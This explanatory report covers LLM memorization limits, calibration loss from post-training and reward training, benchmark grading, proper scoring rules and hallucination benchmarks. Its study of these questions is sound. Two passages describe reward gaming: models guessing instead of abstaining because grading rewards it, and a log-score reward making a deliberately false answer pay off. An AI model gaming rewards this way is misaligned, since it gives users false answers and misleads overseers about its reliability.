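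The adapters on Qwen3.5-2B stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter. Guo and Li attribute this to the limited kinds of change an adapter can make to a model. But *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and notes that the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, Guo and Li's larger adapters could have stored about 42 bits per fact, more than the 31 needed to record the ID numbers exactly. The errors in these runs may therefore come more from how the adapters were trained than from their capacity.

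A large model may also use little of its capacity for arbitrary facts because, according to Guo and Li, common training techniques discourage memorization, and grammar and other regular patterns compete with facts for space. Learning a pattern that appears in millions of sentences lowers the training loss far more than learning one birthday, so the model learns the patterns first. Guo and Li cite experiments by Pan and colleagues on 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, although its text was fluent and grammatical.

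### From judging statements to predicting tokens

Guo and Li's networks learned from statements labeled true or false, whereas pretraining text has no such labels. The log loss has the same formula in both cases, but in pretraining it scores predictions of the next token instead of predictions of whether a statement is true.

The trade-off between forgetting facts and inventing them applies to any system that accepts statements whose score exceeds a threshold. This can include a language model, with the probability it gives a sentence as the score. The more specific result, that the best memory recognizes every fact and gives some non-facts the same score, is proved only for the true-or-false task. A model trained to predict the next token could strike a different balance between forgetting and inventing.

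Xu, Guo and colleagues tested small transformers trained to predict the next token. Each training text consisted of an entity, a relation and a second entity. Some facts were arbitrary, and others followed from them by rules. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The researchers set a threshold at the lowest probability the model gave to the correct ending of any fact, then counted the wrong endings of arbitrary facts whose probability was at or above it.

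Larger models accepted fewer wrong endings, and some accepted none. At a given size, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more wrong endings than those that had to learn 16 or 256, although the number of training facts was the same. This is consistent with rules and facts competing for storage. However, a single badly learned fact can lower the threshold for all the others, which makes the measure sensitive.

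Answering questions can also take less memory than judging statements. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider questions with *K* equally likely answers, exactly one of which is right. To answer a share *D* of the learned questions wrongly, a model needs at least

$$\log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

bits per fact. A birthday therefore takes 8.5 bits to store perfectly, and with only 5 bits a model would get at least 31% of the birthdays it had seen wrong. The membership test still produced errors at 10 bits because it treated each date as a separate statement and also had to reject dates for unfamiliar names. Wang, Xu and Guo let the model know at no cost which questions it has learned.

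They also taught Qwen3-8B random pairings of invented names with digits from 0 to 9, using adapters of three sizes. The table shows the error rate on pairings that were in the training data, where guessing would give 90%:

| Number of facts | Small adapter | Medium adapter | Large adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
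| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The adapters were probably far below their information limit, even though the pattern resembles a memory filling up. Storing 28,672 random digits takes about 95,000 bits, and even the small adapter has roughly 3 million parameters. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, so the models may have needed more training rather than more capacity. Wang, Xu and Guo treat adapter size as only a rough stand-in for memory.

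### Looking facts up

A model with limited memory can consult an external source instead of storing every fact. *T1* (2025) proves that, for addition, a nearly optimal learner doesn't need to memorize any sums if it has a tool that checks whether *a* + *b* = *c*. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument that treats retrieval as access to an oracle, an idealized source of answers. Real databases have gaps and errors, and a system can retrieve the wrong document, so Wang, Xu and Guo describe retrieval as moving the difficulty to search and verification.

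A memory that never rejects a stored item also helps a system decide when to look something up. Bloom's original example was a program for hyphenating a dictionary of 500,000 words. Simple rules covered 90% of them, and the other 10% required a slow search on a disk. The program could store those exceptions in a filter, apply the rules to any word the filter rejected, and search the disk only for the rest. A wrongly accepted word would cause an unnecessary search but not an error.

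A language model with the best memory under log loss could work the same way, rejecting every statement with a score of 0 and looking up the others. At 10 bits per fact, only about one false statement in a thousand would lead to an unnecessary search. A memory that had lost half its facts would lead to fewer searches, but the system would reject the lost facts without looking them up.

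## What post-training does to calibration and hallucination

Most people use post-trained models, and post-training can change both how often a model is wrong and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The best-known measurement of its effect on calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's two calibration plots as evidence that cross-entropy tends to produce calibrated models and that reinforcement learning can undo this.

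A model can become less calibrated and more accurate at the same time. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces some of the errors that a base model copies from its corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Calibration in newer models

Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models are miscalibrated. Many newer assistants are too, but the size of the error varies widely. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open-weight assistants on seven tasks. For tasks with fixed answer choices, they used the probabilities of those choices as the model's confidence. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

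The average calibration error ranged from 0.111 for GLM-4-9B to 0.256 for Gemma-3-4B. GLM-4-9B was well calibrated on most of the tasks with fixed choices, with errors between 0.016 and 0.086, but its error on trivia questions was 0.315. A post-trained model can therefore be well calibrated on some kinds of questions but not others. Without figures for the base versions, we can't tell how much of the error post-training caused.

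Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, did compare models before and after tuning. They trained three base models on two collections of demonstrations, OpenHermes and Tulu 3, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in dozens of languages. They also tried label smoothing to reduce overconfidence. The calibration errors on one of their two tests, which covers 42 languages, were:

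| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Tuning raised calibration error in every case, and smoothing removed most of the increase with little effect on accuracy. On the other test, tuning slightly improved Mistral-7B's calibration, so tuning often damages calibration but not always.

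These models learned from demonstrations with cross-entropy, so a model can lose calibration even if its developers use a proper loss throughout. Cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities only on the training text, and the demonstrations differed from the test questions. In Yoruba, a language missing from the demonstrations, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

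Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence in a more direct way. The model writes an answer, a grader or another model gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If $p^0_i$ is the starting probability of answer *i*, $p_i$ is its new probability and $r_i$ is its expected reward, training maximizes

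$$\sum_i p_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p^0_i}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the old one, and β determines how much it counts. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r_i - \beta\log(p_i/p^0_i)$ must be the same for every answer. It follows that

$$p_i \;\propto\; p^0_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Reward training thus multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

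On a set of questions with two possible answers each, a calibrated model might give the likelier answer 60% and the other 40%, with no information that would improve its estimate for any particular question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With a β of 0.1, the multipliers are $e^{0.6/0.1}$ (403) and $e^{0.4/0.1}$ (54.6). Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 242 and 21.8, which normalize to 92% and 8%, although the first answer is still right only 60% of the time.

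The training has done what its objective asks for, because the model's sampled answers are now right 58% of the time instead of 52%. But its probabilities no longer describe its accuracy. The table shows the result for other starting probabilities, which are also the true chances of being right:

| Starting probability | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
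| 55% | 60% | 77% |
| 60% | 69% | 92% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 93% | 99.9% |

If β is zero, the model puts all its probability on the more likely answer. The expected reward is then the probability the model gives to the right answer, which is the improper score that favors a forecaster who puts 100% on Canberra.

Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, and the rewards are noisier, so the formula gives only a rough picture. But it matches a pattern that Xie and colleagues found in several assistants, whose confidence was close to zero where accuracy was low and jumped almost to one once accuracy passed a certain level. The formula also explains why overconfident probabilities can remain useful for ranking. In the table, answers that are more likely to be right still have higher probabilities, even though the probabilities themselves are wrong.

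### Restoring calibration with cross-entropy

If reward training sharpens the probabilities, more training with cross-entropy might correct them. Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained copies on the same data using cross-entropy on correct answers, reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The table gives averages over the seven tasks. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level.

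| Further training | Accuracy | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Cross-entropy | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Cross-entropy cut the calibration error by almost four-fifths. The other two methods lowered it slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy rather than better confidence.

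The difference matters for a system that searches for documents whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original Qwen3-4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. After training with cross-entropy, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

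The training data covered all seven test tasks, including the questions about whether an answer was correct, so the experiment shows that cross-entropy can restore calibration on familiar tasks. The multilingual results of Huang and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would do so everywhere.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Sharpening explains why a model's confidence can be too high, but not why it answers when it could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. It can give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

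Under right-or-wrong grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If the first abstains on the other 40 and the second guesses and gets 4 of them right, the second scores higher, 64 to 60, even though it made 36 false statements and the first made none. Access to a search engine does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

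Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination tests would solve the problem while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They propose changing those benchmarks so that each question states a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

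$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper misprints the second of these as 2, which would be right for a threshold of two-thirds.) At 75%, the model that abstained in the example would still have 60 points, and the one that guessed would have −44.

Stating the threshold in the question matters because the best behavior depends on it. If the penalty were hidden, a model that often abstains would do better on some tests and one that often guesses would do better on others, whereas a single model could be best at every stated threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is high enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, which does not require the model to state a probability.

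### From thresholds to a proper score

A single threshold rewards the right decision but not an exact probability, since a model with 80% confidence and one with 99% would both answer at a threshold of 75%. If we average over all thresholds, however, we get a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose the model has confidence *q* and answers whenever *q* is greater than *t*. To put the thresholds on a common scale, we multiply each score by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs *t*. The average scores are

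$$\text{right: } \int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \frac{q^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q t\,dt = -\frac{q^2}{2}$$

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score is $pq - q^2/2$, which is highest when *q* equals *p*. This rule is closely related to the Brier score. Doubling the rule's score gives $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. In both cases, this is one point for being right, or zero for being wrong, minus the squared error of the confidence.

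A benchmark that drew its thresholds at random would therefore reward calibrated confidence on average, even though each question had only three possible results.

### Objections to the grading explanation

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over abstaining, however confident the guess sounds. On a test that checks only the date, "probably 3 July, but I'm guessing" would earn the same point as "3 July". Grading therefore better explains why models fail to abstain than why they sound confident. The confident tone may come from the demonstrations and preferences used in training.

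Benchmarks also influence a model only through its developers, who can choose other rewards. For example, Gekhman and colleagues greatly reduced wrong answers by training a model to abstain on facts it didn't know, without any change to public benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues could reply that such a model would rank lower on most leaderboards, since it also gave fewer right answers.

Even with better grading, a model needs accurate confidence estimates. The reward-trained model above assigns 92% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. If it used that figure with a 75% threshold, it would answer every question and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. Developers would have to use the penalties in training, or restore calibration first, for the stated threshold to work as intended.

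Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge limits in their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know"). The categories don't distinguish a trivial slip from a dangerous falsehood, and they fit single questions better than long texts, such as a biography with one mistake. They also leave out other ways of expressing doubt, such as omitting a detail or asking a question.

### Rewarding honest confidence

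Developers can also put a proper score into the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason, give an answer and then state its confidence *q*. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of *q*. This is exactly twice the average over thresholds derived above.

They started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers, and with separate models trained to judge those answers. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets:

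| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate judge (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Same, with a separate judge (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
| Reward with a Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

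The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where the error was still large at 0.21.

The model rewarded only for right answers had the same calibration error as a model that always claims to be 100% sure and is right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The base model's stated confidence was also badly miscalibrated. This is consistent with the finding that base models are often calibrated, because pretraining does not score the confidence a model states in its output.

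The judge trained with the log loss was better calibrated than the one trained with the Brier loss, especially on unfamiliar datasets, where it even had a better Brier score (0.27 against 0.32). This is only one comparison, and it can't test the effect of locality because each answer is either right or wrong.

The Brier term made false answers easier to recognize but did not prevent many of them, since accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed. A system would still have to withhold or flag low-confidence answers.

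### Why the reward uses a bounded score

Damani and colleagues chose the Brier score over the log score because the log score's unlimited penalty can make it pay to give a wrong answer on purpose. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, and it states this honestly. The expected rewards are

$$\text{Brier: } p - p(1-p) = p^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log: } p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

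The Brier reward always rises with *p*, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. With the log score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.07, while a certainly false answer given with 0% confidence receives 0. The model would therefore gain by giving such a false answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

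Giving more weight to correctness reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If a right answer earned 10 points, a deliberate error would score better on average only when the best answer had less than about a 0.01% chance of being right. Turtel and colleagues could use the log score to train a forecaster because their model had to give a probability for a fixed event and could not choose an easier one to predict.

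Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score works if correctness has enough weight, but a bound is not strictly necessary. If we average the penalties $t/(1-t)$ over all thresholds without rescaling them, a right answer scores *q* and a wrong one scores $q + \log(1-q)$, which has no lower limit. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.23, and a deliberate error with 0% confidence again receives 0. The most likely answer is still the best one to give, because a more likely answer has at least as high an expected score at every threshold.

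### Teaching a model to match a distribution

Reward training can also narrow the range of a model's answers when no single answer is correct. If many people ask for a random city, the answers should vary, but assistants tend to name the same few. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tried to correct this with calibration fine-tuning. Here "calibration" means matching a requested distribution, not having accurate confidence in facts.

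They trained 12 assistants, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to generate random numbers from named mathematical distributions. One version of the method calculates the correct probability of every next token. For example, if the possible outputs are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each digit is a token, the first digit should have an 80% chance of being 1. After a 1, the next digit should have a 62.5% chance of being 0. This version trains the model by minimizing the KL divergence from these probabilities to the model's. The other version draws numbers from the distribution and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy.

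Both versions reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution not in the training data. They performed about equally well with the same number of training steps. We would expect this from the theory of proper scoring rules, since cross-entropy on enough samples has the same optimum as training on the full distribution.

The effect extended to requests in ordinary language. With the first version, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% when Qwen3-14B was given each open-ended request, such as one for a random city, 100 times. Diversity increased in 8 of the 12 models but fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. Arithmetic also got worse, perhaps because the training used only short answers without reasoning. Scores on a short version of TruthfulQA hardly changed, so there is little sign that better random sampling makes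 a model more truthful.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

To find out whether newer models hallucinate less, we need tests that penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Kalai and colleagues propose this grading for a confidence threshold of 50%, although *AA-Omniscience* uses the same penalty for every question.

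When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that Anthropic's models led because they gave few wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's ranked high mainly because they answered more questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the model's score mainly to accuracy and noted that only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero.

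Scores were much higher a year later. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger. Models did about equally well on public and private questions, so they probably hadn't just memorized the public ones.

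The test also has a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. It measures what a model does when it doesn't produce the right answer, whether it guesses, gives a partial answer or abstains. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its overall score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. From the published figures we can estimate how the two models would compare under other penalties:

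| Result | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial answer or abstention | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is far more likely to abstain when it doesn't have the right answer, so which one is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The comparison at a penalty of 3 assumes that neither model would change its behavior, though a model might abstain more often if its prompt stated the penalty.

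A model cannot score well just by abstaining often. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It was not among the top three overall, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Google's models led at first through knowledge and, about a year later, through abstention. Developers face the same popular benchmarks but have produced models with very different hallucination rates, which suggests that their post-training choices matter at least as much as the benchmarks. Differences in pretraining may also contribute, since the questions a more knowledgeable model can't answer are different and probably harder.

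### Invented references and outdated facts

Invented references have become much rarer. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 newer models to repeat the tests behind 50 well-known findings. In one of the original tests, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

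This fits the view of Kalai and Vempala that calibration does not force models to invent references. Queen and Zou found that hallucinations about specialized subjects and of nonexistent software packages had become less common but had not disappeared. Facts about specialized subjects are more likely to be rare in the training data, so under the theory we would also expect slower progress there. But the new results don't show whether models stopped inventing references because they have learned more facts or because they have learned to leave out low-confidence references.

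Everyday questions can produce a different kind of error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. A model can be well calibrated about the text it learned from and still give an outdated answer with high confidence. Penalties for guessing would therefore do little to prevent this kind of error, and the system would need to check a current source.
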